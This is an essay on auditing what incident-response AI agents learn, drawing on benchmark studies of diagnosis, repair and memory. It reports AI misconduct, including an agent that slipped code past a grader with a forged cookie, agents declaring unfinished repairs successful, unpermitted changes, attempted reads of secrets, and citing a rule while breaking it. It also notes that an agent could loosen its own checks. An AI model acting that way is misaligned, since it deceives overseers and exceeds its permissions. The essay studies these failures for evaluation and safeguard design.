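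Finally, the agent must not be able to change the checks. SDO keeps its health checks in the same repository where the responder commits new detectors. Li and colleagues intend the health checks to be independent of the responder, but the commit rules they describe don't test whether a detector has become more lenient. An operator could add a rule that rejects any change the agent makes to the health checks.

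In an early version of Fu and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 hid code in a request with a forged cookie, and the pod that graded the task ran the code. The researchers blame their own environment, which lacked the instructions the agent needed to submit its work. An agent in production can also face a task it has no proper way to finish.

### What a separate judge changed

Li and colleagues tested the value of a separate judge while SDO deployed 11 applications from source code. In one arrangement, a single agent built each application and decided when it was working. In the other, SDO's health judge wrote the checks and had the deploying agent keep working until the checks passed. A load generator, which imitates users' requests, then determined which deployments worked.

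| Arrangement | Working deployments | Mean time | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 4 of 11 | 46 minutes | 6.2 million |
| With health judge | 11 of 11 | 107 minutes | 21.9 million |

The single agent declared success on all 11 applications, but it had only partly deployed seven of them. It declared Train Ticket complete before deploying all 41 of its services. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent lost track of the overall objective as its context filled with build details, and accepted local progress as success.

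With the judge, the mean time more than doubled and token use was 3.5 times as high. Per working deployment, though, runs with the judge took less time than the single agent (about 107 minutes, compared with 127) and used about 28 per cent more tokens (about 22 million, compared with 17 million).

A difference of seven applications out of 11 is unlikely to be chance, but the judge's independence may not explain all of it. The runs with a judge also lasted longer, and a single agent made to keep working might have fixed some of its failures. The judge kept its checks tied to the load generator that later scored the deployments. The 11 successes therefore show that SDO met that standard, which may not cover everything users need.

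The experiment also tested deployment, not learning from incidents, and Li and colleagues did not compare the playbooks SDO writes with and without the judge. The result supports the narrower point that an agent that marks its own work can stop far too early. SDO's responder would start writing a lesson when it stops.

### Recovery, cause and diagnosis

Even a perfect health check shows only that the service recovered, not why. Suppose the payment service passes all five checks after a rollback. The rollback may have removed the leak, or light traffic may have kept memory use low. To find out whether the rollback caused the recovery, someone has to compare the result with what would have happened without it, for example by reproducing the fault and leaving the release in place.

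The diagnosis can be wrong even if the rollback did cause the recovery. The agent might roll back a release because it believes the release contains a slow database query. If the release had a different fault, the rollback would still work, and the agent would store a wrong lesson about database queries. Before trusting a lesson, an operator therefore needs to check whether the service recovered, whether the action caused the recovery, and whether the diagnosis was right.

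Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenRCA 2.0* that existing datasets for testing diagnosis make the task too easy. The datasets label the root cause but not the path from it to the symptom, so a model can do well by matching patterns. *DataTrace* (2026), which describes a similar test for data systems, reports that Fang and colleagues found many correct identifications that the model had no evidence to support.

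A diagnosis can also be correct but incomplete. In the payment incident, checkout's retries turned slow payments into an outage. If the agent blames only the release, the rollback will still restore service, but the lesson will omit the retries. The next slow dependency could then cause the same kind of outage.

To check the reasoning behind a diagnosis, researchers need to know how the fault spread through the system. Fang and colleagues injected the faults themselves, so they knew where each one started and could reconstruct its path to the symptom. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) takes a similar approach, combining the record of the injected fault with measurements from before and after it and a map of which services call one another. In the payment example, the path would run from the payment service, where the release caused memory to grow, to checkout, where the retries started.

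The agent then reports its own version of the path for comparison. But in *Beyond Fault Localization*, the agent can include links it never investigated, so it might guess part of the path from the service map. A further safeguard is to score the evidence the agent consulted. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) does this on 400 fault cases, because a correct final answer alone might come from "keyword luck".

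A company has no such answer key for a real outage. Engineers can investigate the cause afterwards, but they may also be wrong. Injected faults are therefore the best way to measure how often an agent's diagnoses are right, although they cannot show whether a particular diagnosis in production is correct.

An agent can also diagnose an incident correctly and still choose an invalid recovery action. Fu and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues in which this happened in 39.5 to 62.0 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents. An operator who checked only the diagnosis would miss all of these failures.

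### Scoring each stage from sealed records

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent on diagnosis and repair together. The agent looks after a live application for about 90 minutes while the benchmark injects about 60 faults. Every two minutes, the agent wakes, reads the alerts and decides what to do. The benchmark seals a record of the alerts, actions and measurements, and programs calculate the score from it afterwards, so the agent gets no credit for merely reporting a repair.

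Each fault can earn credit at three stages:

- *a* is 1 if the agent correctly links the fault's alerts to an incident, and 0 otherwise.
- *b* is 1 if it names exactly the right service and the faulty item within it, such as a release or a setting.
- *c* is 1 if it acts on an affected service and the fault's symptoms clear and stay clear. When the benchmark saw no symptoms, it checks that the agent corrected the faulty item.

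The benchmark also sets *d* to 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation at any time in the run, such as reading a protected secret. The score out of 100 is:

score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3

Because the scores are multiplied, the agent gets credit for naming the cause only if it has linked the alerts correctly, and for a repair only if it has done both. An agent that fixes a fault without identifying its cause therefore gets no credit for the fix. This scoring is strict, but it suits an operator who wants to know which repairs the agent should learn from.

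Suppose the payment company runs the test with four faults:

1. The agent links the leak's alerts, blames the new release and rolls it back. The service stays healthy, so the fault earns (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.
2. It links the alerts from a second fault and names the right service, but blames the wrong setting. It restarts the service, and the symptoms soon return. The fault earns 1/3.
3. It files the alerts from a third fault under the second incident. Each incident can match only one fault, so this one earns 0.
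4. It misses the last fault, which also earns 0.

The average is 1/3, so the score is 33.3. An attempt by the agent to read a protected secret would have halved the score to 16.7, even if the system had blocked it.

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, most of them with two different models. The best score, 41.3, went to a system that grouped alerts by fixed rules and asked the model Kimi K2.5 once per round for a diagnosis and a repair plan. On average across three applications, this system linked 77.5 per cent of faults to their alerts and located 49.1 per cent, but repaired only 1.7 per cent. No method repaired more than 2.4 per cent. A simple script with no language model came second overall, with 33.5.

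An agent could score 66.7 without repairing anything, so the rates for each stage are more informative than the total score. The repair rates also reflect a harsh test, in which about six faults were active at once and the benchmark removed each one after four to twelve minutes. In shorter runs with only five faults each, one agent's score rose from 25.4 to 38.9, and the share of faults it handled from start to finish rose from zero to 16.7 per cent. Tian and colleagues caution that these runs differed in other ways too.

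The benchmark removes faults on a schedule and gives no credit for recovery after that, so an earlier recovery is good evidence that the agent did something useful. However, any action on an affected service can count as the repair. If the agent restarts the checkout service and rolls back the payments service at the same time, the score won't show which action worked, and a useful lesson has to include that.

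Tian and colleagues also compared the harm to users with the harm in a run where the same faults occurred and nobody intervened. One agent reduced the number of failed or slow requests to 77.4 per cent of that level. Another increased it to 150.5 per cent, so its users would have been better off without it, even though it had correctly located about 40 per cent of the faults.

### Repairs that only look finished

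Fu and colleagues gave agents an hour for each task and far fewer faults at once. An agent passes only if it clears two sets of checks, called the outcome gate and the safety gate. The outcome gate measures errors, delays and completed work during three minutes of fresh traffic after the agent finishes. The safety gate tests whether the repair survives, whether protected data is intact and whether the agent stayed within its permitted changes.

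Agents still failed often. The researchers ran 3,000 trials of ten models at several reasoning settings. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a success rate of 65 per cent in the paper's conclusion but 60.0 per cent in a breakdown by task. The abstract gives the best result as 64.3 per cent. Each model had only 60 trials at each setting, so the difference between 60 and 65 per cent is three trials.

Across all models, 2,129 trials passed the outcome gate, which checks for recovery, but 990 of these failed the safety gate. An agent that learned from every recovery would have drawn nearly half its lessons from repairs that broke a rule or did not last.

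Fu and colleagues also sorted the failures by type, and a trial could have more than one type. In 782 failures, the repair was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits. In 448, the agent changed something it had no permission to change. These counts are out of 1,948 failures, 87 more than the gate results imply, so they are best read as approximate.

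In 1,638 trials, agents took every action in the reference solution, but only 59 per cent of those trials passed. In 340 of the failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining, or the fault had left duplicate records behind. In most of the other failures, the agent failed a safety check, often because it kept making changes after the correct repair. In 38 trials, for example, it fixed a connection limit and then raised it too far.

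A verdict on a whole trial therefore doesn't show whether each action in it was correct. If the agent discards everything from a failed trial, it may lose the correct repair along with the mistake that followed. It would need to separate the repair from the mistake before storing or rejecting a lesson.

An agent can also report success in good faith and be wrong. Fu and colleagues altered one task by adding an outside process that restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that the fault was resolved. Each time, it had happened to test the database just before the fault returned, and the test had succeeded. The outcome checks rejected all 11 reports.

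### What several checks can repair

Every check stands in for what the owner wants, so an agent can pass it without doing what the owner wants. Suppose the agent makes the payment service answer "accepted" at once and process the slow payments overnight. The service now responds within half a second and charges each customer once. But a shop that waits for the money before shipping an order will ship it a day late.

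The company could add an hourly check that compares accepted payments with the bank's records. This works because the bank's records come from a different system, which the agent can't change. If two checks each miss one bad repair in ten, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss one in 100. But if both use the same payment log and the log omits refused customers, the second check may not catch anything the first one missed.

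Checks can also inherit the same mistake from the owner's original statement. If the owner never mentions refunds, five programs written from that statement may all fail to check them. Asking someone with a different view of the service, such as someone in customer support, is more likely to reveal the omission than writing another program from the same statement.

More checks also reject more good repairs. If each of five independent checks wrongly fails 2 per cent of good repairs, together they will reject almost 10 per cent. A list of permitted changes can exclude a good repair that its author didn't think of. The company could keep rejected repairs for review instead of letting the agent treat every rejection as proof that its action was wrong.

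Adding health checks does not show whether an action caused the recovery or whether the diagnosis was right. A hundred healthy readings after a rollback would not disprove the mistaken belief that a database query caused the delay.

The owner will sometimes have to change the standard, for instance after an outage that every check missed. The agent should not make that change, and the company should record which version of the checks each lesson passed. Lessons that passed only the old version need retesting, because the agent may have learned some of them from repairs that the new checks would reject.

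## Reading what the agent has learned

After defining the test of success, an engineer can read the agent's memory. This takes little effort and puts no live service at risk. The engineer can reject some lessons from reading alone and see what still needs testing in the others.

### An audit record for lesson A

The engineer first lists everything in memory that can change what the agent does: notes, playbooks, scripts and detectors, including any that people wrote and the agent later edited. For each lesson, the engineer should then:

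1. find the incidents it came from and read what the agent did in them;
2. compare the current version with earlier ones;
3. search later trajectories for actions that may have relied on it;
4. write down when it applies, including any conditions it leaves out;
5. name a person who is responsible for it.

An incident at PagerDuty, which sells incident-management software, shows why the last step matters. Mayo (2025) recalls in *Context Over Cleverness* that the company's engineers documented a rare fault that created duplicate records through one interface. They wrote a safe clean-up procedure, planned a permanent fix and moved on. More than two years later the fault returned by a different route. Nobody immediately connected it with the old note, and the response took almost three hours. Someone responsible for that note would have had a reason to check whether the permanent fix had been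 made.

Suppose the payment company's agent has held lesson A for six months. The completed record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lesson | "Restart the pod when latency rises" |
| Form | Text, in the agent's general notes |
| Source | One incident, the payment leak. Latency fell after a restart. The agent ran no query to distinguish between possible causes. |
| First version | "Restarting the payment pod lowered latency after the new release" |
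| Change | Three weeks later the agent merged several notes and dropped the words "payment" and "after the new release" |
| Later use | In the prompt during 20 incidents. The agent restarted a pod in 12 of them and cited the lesson in nine. |
| Stated cause | None |
| Stated condition | Latency is rising |
| Missing conditions | Memory has climbed since the release; other copies of the service can take over the traffic |
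| Evidence against | Latency rose again within a day after five of the 12 restarts. In one other incident the database was slow and the pod's memory use was flat. |
| Owner | None until this audit; now the lead payments engineer |
| Decision | Withdraw the lesson and test a narrower one |

Reading lesson A settles one of the four tests of a correct lesson, the test of cause, because the lesson doesn't name a cause. If it did, the trajectory would show whether the agent had looked for that cause, but not whether the agent was right about it.

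Reading a learned rule can also show that it is too broad. A single counterexample, such as the slow database, is enough. Showing that a narrower rule had the right scope would be much harder, because the records contain only the incidents that have happened so far.

The evidence on the action is incomplete. Five relapses suggest that a restart is often a temporary fix, but lesson A omits this. Someone would have to try a rollback on the same fault to find out whether it would have worked better. The engineer also has to read the current code and configuration to check whether the lesson still holds, but lesson A includes no release, cache or setting to look up.

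The engineer can therefore reject lesson A from the records alone. A better lesson, such as "roll back when memory has climbed steadily since the release", could still be wrong even if the engineer read it the same way and found no fault.

### Tracing a lesson to its evidence

Finding the source incidents is easier if the agent has to name them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes systems that require an agent to cite specific episodes for each general conclusion it stores. For example, an agent that concluded an interface was unreliable would have to cite three occasions when the interface failed.

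A reviewer can check the cited episodes, but Du cautions that they may be unrepresentative. Lesson A could cite seven real restarts after which latency stayed down, even though the lesson itself had prompted those restarts. Du describes a related trap in which an agent wrongly decides that an interface always fails with a certain setting, stops using the setting, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

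The source also needs to identify who supplied each claim. Du recommends that an agent give more weight to what a user stated than to what it inferred. In an incident record, "the database team confirmed that the index was missing" and "the index was probably missing" can easily become the same sentence after one or two summaries.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software for running an agent continuously over weeks, with its memory in append-only logs. Each change adds a new entry and leaves the old ones in place, and the software works out the current state by replaying the entries in order. An operator can trace any stored fact back to the cycle of input, reasoning and action that created it.

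The logs from Brady's 23-day deployment include 24,035 cycle-log entries, so an auditor would have to search them rather than read them through. Springdrift also reduces its confidence in a fact as the fact ages:

confidence after *t* days = initial confidence × 2^(−*t*/30)

By default, the agent's confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days, though an operator can change that period. A fact stored with a confidence of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after a month and 0.2 after two. An auditor who wants to know why the agent relied on a fact needs its confidence on the day the agent acted, not today's. Brady ran one copy of the system for one operator and offers the results as an illustration, not as proof that the design works in general.

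### Version control and the commit gate

SDO keeps its playbooks, scripts and detectors in the same Git repository as the application. Git is a version-control system that records each set of changes as a commit, so an engineer can compare this memory before and after any session and read only what changed. When the fault was in the application's own files, the fix that ended the incident is also in the repository, and the engineer can read it alongside the lesson.

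Lost details can be hard to notice when reading changes one session at a time. In the audit record, the agent dropped two details from lesson A while merging notes, an edit that could pass for tidying. Du gives a similar example, in which an agent repeatedly summarises a week of work. A rare but important instruction, never to call the production database directly, might be kept in the first summary but gone by the third. Comparing the newest version with the oldest makes such losses easier to see.

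The comparison also has to include code. Li and colleagues inspected SDO's Git history and found that agents had written scripts for commands they kept repeating. Some of these scripts grew into larger tools, and the agents rewrote playbooks to call them. If an agent later changes one of these tools, every playbook that calls it will work differently, even though the playbook's text stays the same.

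SDO checks new files to confirm that detectors compile and that the playbooks they name exist. Every commit to its memory must pass both checks. The responder can run the same checks while editing. If a detector fails after the responder has finished, SDO sends the same session back to fix it.

Suppose the responder turned lesson A into a detector that fires when latency passes half a second and names a playbook called "restart-pod". The code compiles and the playbook exists, so SDO accepts both. The gate keeps broken files out of memory, but it can't check whether restarting the pod is the right response.

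SDO's prompt includes requirements that the gate doesn't enforce, such as a decide step. It also instructs the responder to write for the next agent rather than narrate the incident. That instruction and the placeholders make a playbook harder to trace, and the list of what a playbook should contain omits source incidents and an owner. A company could extend the gate to reject any playbook that lacks an incident number, a decide step or a named owner. The gate could then check that each field is filled in, but not that the entry is true.

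Placeholders may also weaken another SDO safeguard. When an application change removes or renames something that a playbook or detector refers to, SDO marks that entry for review. A playbook written entirely in placeholders contains few names for this check to match. The check would also miss the repair that makes the payment leak impossible, because a developer can limit the cache without renaming anything.

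Mayo explains that after an incident, PagerDuty's agent keeps a "recollection" of which evidence mattered, what it tried and what didn't help. The system turns this into a versioned playbook only if a person declares the pattern definitive. The playbook contains the same evidence and steps, plus any preconditions. When the agent recalls past incidents, it quotes the original log lines and runbook text so that responders can check them.

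The approval is only as reliable as the preconditions, because the leak and the slow database could match the same playbook. The system matches a playbook to a new alert by removing details that vary, such as timestamps, and comparing what remains. Mayo is writing about the company's own product and leaves open whether the agent gets meaningfully better after dozens of incidents on a service.

### Which actions a lesson affected

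A lesson's history shows where it came from, but the engineer also needs to know how it has affected the agent's work since. *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reports this for coding agents. Before each turn, the developer sees which memory items the agent plans to use and can add or remove some. After the turn, the system reviews the whole exchange in a separate branch of the conversation and gives each item one of four verdicts. The table applies these verdicts to a rule that might replace lesson A: "before restarting a pod, check whether its memory has climbed since the last release".

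| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped | The item changed what the agent did | The agent finds that memory is flat and investigates the database instead |
| Violated | The agent did not follow the item | The agent restarts the pod without checking |
| Not applicable | Nothing in the turn called for the item | The fault is an expired security certificate |
| No visible effect | The item left no trace in the turn | The agent finds the slow database from an error message and never considers a restart |

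MemoSync labels a verdict "self-reported" if it rests on the agent's own citation and "audit-found" if it comes from the review. In one example, a project's rule is to store prices as whole cents, so a $12.50 order should be charged as 1250, but the agent charges 12.5. The review marks the rule as violated and shows the developer the line. Each verdict is added to the item's history, and after repeated violations the system suggests revising the item.

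These verdicts measure whether the agent followed its memory, not whether the memory was right. An agent that follows lesson A during a database slowdown is marked "shaped", and one that sensibly ignores it is marked "violated". After repeated violations, an engineer should therefore check the lesson as well as the agent.

Zhang and colleagues tested MemoSync with 132 people who had used AI coding assistants. Each person built parts of two web applications over four sessions with the same underlying agent. One group used MemoSync. The second group had automatic memory, which they could view as a summary and change only by asking. The third shared an editable text file with the agent. After each session, participants rated how fully the agent had applied each memory item, and a language model made the same ratings from the finished code.

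| Memory | Task score | Average gap between the two ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MemoSync | 59.8% | 0.19 |
| Automatic | 47.7% | 0.42 |
| Shared text file | 51.1% | 0.38 |

MemoSync users did better work and had a more accurate idea of what the agent had applied. They also checked the memory about 70 times over the four sessions, compared with seven to nine in the other groups, but did not report a heavier workload.

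The study is weaker evidence that the audit catches violations. In every group, the finished code reflected around 90 per cent or more of what participants wanted the agent to remember, so someone who assumed the agent had followed everything would usually have been right. Zhang and colleagues compared whole systems, so they cannot say how much of the benefit came from the audit. They also report no accuracy figure for the four verdicts. Human reviewers agreed with a language model on 97.5 per cent of 200 sampled items, but that model scored the finished code for the study and did not produce MemoSync's verdicts.

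The group with the text file could read the agent's entire memory, yet they were the least accurate when asked how completely the agent remembered each item. Every item in that questionnaire was fully stored, so participants could score well by being confident as well as by knowing the answer. Still, the result fits earlier interviews, in which developers said they rarely read their instruction files in full as the files grew. An engineer with hundreds of playbooks will probably learn more by starting from the agent's recent actions and reading the lessons behind them than by reading the playbooks from the beginning.

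### Why a citation is weak evidence

The simplest way to find out which lesson an agent used is to have the agent cite it. MemoSync instructs the agent to write an item's identifier whenever it acts on that item, and the interface displays the citation if the identifier exists. This check shows only that the cited item is real, not that the agent followed it. In another of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, the agent cites a rule to calculate order totals from stored prices, never from the customer's request, while announcing that it is reading the total from the request.

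Even when the action matches the lesson, the lesson may not have caused it. Restarting a slow service is common advice that probably appears many times in a language model's training data. An agent might cite lesson A because it fits, when it would have restarted the pod anyway. A lesson can also influence an agent that never mentions it. In the audit record, the agent cited lesson A in nine of 12 restarts, but the lesson might have caused all 12 or none.

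A separate auditor does not remove this problem, since it reads the same transcript and cannot see what the agent would have done without the lesson. "Violated" is often easier to verify than "shaped" because anyone can compare 12.5 with 1250. "Shaped" is a causal claim, so to test it an engineer has to rerun the incident without the lesson (a memory ablation).

### Reading a controller through a decision tree

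None of this works for a lesson stored in a model's weights. If the model is a controller, an engineer can fit a simpler model to its decisions and read that model instead.

The usual choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Take a neural network that decides how many servers to run:

1. The engineer records many states, such as traffic, latency and time of day, with the action the controller chose in each.
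2. A program finds the questions that best predict those actions and arranges them in a tree.
3. The tree runs the servers in a simulator. Its small errors lead to states that the controller had not visited, so the engineer asks the controller what it would do there, adds the answers and fits the tree again.
4. The program prunes branches that add little, until a person can read the result.

Suppose the finished tree first checks whether it is after 8 a.m. and adds servers if it is. The controller has probably learned to respond to the time of day instead of demand, because traffic always rose at eight in its training data. It will add servers on a public holiday even if traffic stays low, and it may react too slowly to a surge at midnight.

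*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) took this approach with Metis, which turned neural-network controllers into decision trees that performed almost as well. One of the controllers, Pensieve, chose the quality of streamed video. Its tree relied heavily on the quality of the previous segment, and the analysis showed that Pensieve hardly ever chose some of the intermediate quality levels. Its average score had not made this gap obvious.

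Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, used a related tool, Trustee, to look for shortcuts in published models that classify network traffic. One model appeared to be good at recognising traffic from virtual private networks. Its tree showed that it could separate this traffic from other traffic using a few details of the packet data that reflected how the dataset's creators had recorded it, and these details would not help on another network. The models in the study only classified traffic, but a controller trained on a narrow set of recordings could learn the same kind of shortcut.

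A tree is useful only if it behaves like the model it stands in for. Fidelity is how closely the two agree. The simplest measure is the share of test states in which they choose the same action, so if they agree on 970 of 1,000 states, fidelity is 97 per cent. Fidelity does not measure whether the actions are good, so a tree that perfectly copies a bad controller still has a fidelity of 100 per cent.

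*Agua* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations based on low-level measurements, such as the state of a buffer a few steps earlier, leave operators with too much to work out. Its method explains a controller's choice through broader concepts such as "volatile network conditions". It learns one mapping from the controller's internal state to the concepts and another from the concepts to the action. The resulting explanations are easier to read, but they can't mention a problem, such as a memory leak, that is missing from the list of concepts.

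Decision trees suit controllers with a fixed set of measurements and actions, which an agent that reads logs and writes its own commands doesn't have. An engineer could still fit a tree to one narrow decision, such as predicting whether a fine-tuned model will recommend a restart from latency, memory use and time since the last release.

### What reading can miss

If the engineer replaces lesson A with the rule about checking memory growth, everything in the file will be correct, but the agent may keep restarting pods. It might fail to retrieve the new rule, or another note might still recommend a restart. The behaviour could also come from the model's weights, which the edit would not change. Du reports that agents sometimes ignore the records they retrieve or use them inconsistently. One developer told Zhang and colleagues that an agent had apologised for breaking an instruction and then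 broken it again.

A decision tree can mislead in a different way, because fidelity is an average. Suppose the engineer tests the server controller's tree on 10,000 states, and only 40 of them come from a memory leak after a release. The tree could be wrong about all 40 and still have a fidelity of 99.6 per cent. Pruning makes this more likely, since a branch that only 40 states reach adds little to overall fidelity. The engineer can measure fidelity separately for the states where a mistake would be serious, and add more of them to the test, but only if they know which states those are and can produce them. If neither the logs nor the simulator contains a leak, the tree gives no reliable information about what the controller would do in one.

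## Testing lessons on replayed and injected faults

If neither the logs nor the simulator contains a leak, an engineer can create one in a test copy of the service. The engineer can also replay an old incident from its recorded logs and measurements. With either method, the engineer can observe what a lesson makes the agent do, which can't be determined just by reading the lesson.

Replays use incidents that really happened, so Zhao and colleagues place them one grade above injected faults in their scale of evidence. They caution, however, that replays still have the benefit of hindsight. A replay can also test which evidence the agent consults and which action it chooses, but not whether the action works, because the recording doesn't change in response to what the agent does. If the payment company's staff rolled back the leaking release, and in the replay the agent restarts the pod instead,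 the recording will still show the effect of the rollback.

An injected fault lets the agent act on a running system. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 90 such problems. For each one, the benchmark starts an application on Kubernetes, sends it user traffic and damages something, such as a port number or a disk. The agent submits a diagnosis and later a repair. Programs check the repair, and a language model marks the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions. The model's verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

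Clark and colleagues advise injecting defects rather than symptoms. To reproduce the payment leak, an engineer could deploy a release with an unlimited cache. Rolling back that release would stop the leak. If the engineer instead ran a second program that uses up the pod's memory, a rollback would not stop that program, and a correct lesson would fail the test.

### Running the agent with and without a lesson

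In a memory ablation, the engineer runs the same agent on the same incidents with and without its memory:

1. Copy the agent's memory and block any changes to the copy.
2. Rebuild the test service, start normal traffic and inject the fault.
3. Run the agent with the frozen memory. Record its actions, its diagnosis, the time it takes and whether the service passes the owner's checks.
4. Rebuild the service with the same fault and run the agent without the memory.
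5. Repeat the pair several times, because a language model can respond differently to identical incidents.

The freeze stops the agent from carrying lessons from the first test incident into the second. The model, tools, permissions and general instructions should also stay the same, or the engineer can't attribute a difference in results to memory.

Removing the whole memory measures the combined effect of all the lessons. To test one lesson, such as "restart the pod when latency rises", the engineer removes only that lesson. If the agent still restarts pods just as often, the engineer can run it with no memory to see whether the behavior comes from another note or from the model itself.

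### Four sets of cases

A lesson that helps in one incident can do harm in another, so the engineer needs several kinds of test incident. The table compares lesson A with a possible replacement: "roll back when memory has climbed steadily since the release and did not do so under the previous version".

| Set | Test case | With a correct lesson, the agent | With lesson A, the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
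| Same cause, new details | A new release of checkout leaks memory through the same caching library | Rolls back the checkout release | Restarts checkout, and the leak returns within hours |
| Same symptoms, another cause | The database is slow and the payment service's memory use is flat | Leaves the release alone and investigates the database | Restarts the payment pod and interrupts payments |
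| Wholly new fault | A security certificate has expired, so payments fail | Works about as well as it would without memory | Wastes time on a restart if retries also raise latency |
| Healthy state | Latency rises from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, within the half-second objective | Changes nothing | Restarts a healthy pod |

The first set shows whether the agent can use the lesson beyond the incident that produced it. The second and fourth show whether the lesson is too broad. The lesson should make little difference in the third, so a drop in success there would mean that irrelevant memories distract the agent.

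The healthy cases should include some that nearly match the lesson's condition. Suppose a new release has a cache with a size limit, and memory climbs for an hour while the cache fills, then levels off. An agent with the replacement lesson might roll back this harmless release after 30 minutes. The engineer would then have to add to the condition that memory must keep climbing after the cache has had time to fill.

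Each set needs its own score, because an agent that never acts would get full marks on the healthy cases, and a single average could hide its failures elsewhere. The engineer should also score diagnosis separately from repair. In SREGym, agents that began with a wrong diagnosis still repaired the fault in 22 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the agent and whether unrelated disturbances were present. Clark and colleagues found that some of these agents matched a familiar symptom to an action that happened to work, while others noticed the fault persisted and tried again with a new explanation.

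### SDO became faster, not more accurate

Li and colleagues' experiment covers the first and third sets. SDO learned from 50 incidents that the researchers generated from SREGym's faults. They then froze its memory and tested SDO on two sets of 30 incidents. One set repeated known root causes with new details, such as a different service or port number. The other used only fault types that were not in the training incidents. For comparison, the researchers also tested an agent without memory on both sets.

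| Test set | Memory | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known faults, new details | None | 70.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Known faults, new details | SDO | 66.7% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| New faults | None | 63.3% | 76.7% | 56.7% |
| New faults | SDO | 60.0% | 73.3% | 56.7% |

On known faults, memory cut the median time from 584 to 282 seconds and median token use from 5.4 million to 2.2 million. SDO was faster at every point in the distribution, although in four of the 30 incidents it fell back on open-ended investigation and took about as long as the agent without memory. Memory did not improve the success rate, which Li and colleagues explain by noting that most incidents combined several faults and both agents sometimes fixed only some of them.

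The clock stops when the agent declares the incident resolved, and both agents left more than a quarter of the known-fault incidents unrepaired, so the times include some premature declarations. A playbook can also shorten the time by leading an agent to a wrong conclusion sooner. Separate times for successful and failed repairs would be more informative.

On new faults, SDO took about as long as the agent without memory but used 17.7 per cent more tokens at the median. The detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks in nine of these 30 incidents.

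The two agents differed in more than their stored lessons. SDO's agent had instructions to write scripts and examples in its playbooks, and it wrote analysis scripts in 83 per cent of incidents with new faults, compared with 53 per cent for the other agent. Scripts can save time by combining many commands into one. They probably don't explain the halved time on known faults, because SDO was no faster on new faults despite writing more scripts. Researchers could rule them out by giving the same instructions to an agent with an empty memory.

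Li and colleagues did not report separate tests on look-alike faults or healthy states, where lesson A would do the most damage. Some of the nine irrelevant suggestions may have come from look-alikes, but the researchers did not select the incidents to test for them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about lessons like A.

### Whether the agent finds the lesson

A correct lesson has no effect if the agent never retrieves it. Li and colleagues tested retrieval separately, using the same playbooks and 60 incidents to compare three ways of choosing playbooks at the start of an incident. Precision is the share of suggested playbooks that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant playbooks that the method suggested. If an incident has three relevant playbooks and a method suggests four playbooks, including two relevant ones, its precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/3.

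| Method | Precision | Recall | New-fault incidents with a false suggestion | Median time | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.08 | 0.40 | 100% | 64.4 seconds | 62,000 |
| Search by a language model | 0.53 | 0.77 | 17% | 483.4 seconds | 148,000 |
| SDO's detectors | 0.48 | 0.73 | 30% | 10.8 seconds | 0 |

Text similarity did badly partly because playbooks use placeholders to make them reusable, while incident text includes particular services and errors, so the two have few words in common. The method also returns the five nearest playbooks even when none is relevant, so it gave a false suggestion for every new fault.

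The language model was slightly more accurate than the detectors, but its median search took over eight minutes. The agent without memory took less than ten minutes for a whole incident. Much of SDO's speed therefore seems to depend on using a fast program to find the lesson.

The detectors still missed 27 per cent of the relevant playbooks. In a live incident, the agent can look again as it learns more, so it may find some of them later. An engineer who sees no effect from a lesson should check whether the agent retrieved it before deciding the lesson is useless.

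### How many incidents a test needs

On known faults, SDO both diagnosed and repaired 18 of 30 incidents (60 per cent), and the agent without memory did so for 19 (63.3 per cent). If the two groups were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 28 points worse with memory to 21 points better. The experiment can't rule out that memory is seriously harmful or considerably helpful.

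An engineer can work out beforehand how many incidents would be enough. Suppose success without memory is 63 per cent, and the company wants to detect a fall to 53 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With different incidents in each group, the number needed per group is approximately:

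n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. With p₁ = 0.63 and p₂ = 0.53:

n = 7.84 × (0.233 + 0.249) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 380

That makes about 760 runs. They would take about 90 hours at SDO's median times, not counting the time to rebuild the service between runs.

Pairing can reduce the number of incidents needed. If the agent faces each incident once with memory and once without, a difficult incident affects both results equally, and the comparison depends only on incidents where one run succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the agent succeeds on 15 per cent of incidents only without memory and on 5 per cent only with it. Its success rate still falls by ten points with memory, but about 155 incidents, or 310 runs, are enough to detect the fall. Pairing helps because the two runs usually agree. If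 the results on each incident were unrelated, the company would still need about 380 incidents.

Li and colleagues tested both agents on the same incidents but published only the totals. Memory might have made one repair fail and changed no other outcome, or it might have made six fail and five others succeed. An engineer deciding whether to keep a lesson would want to read the individual cases where the outcome changed.

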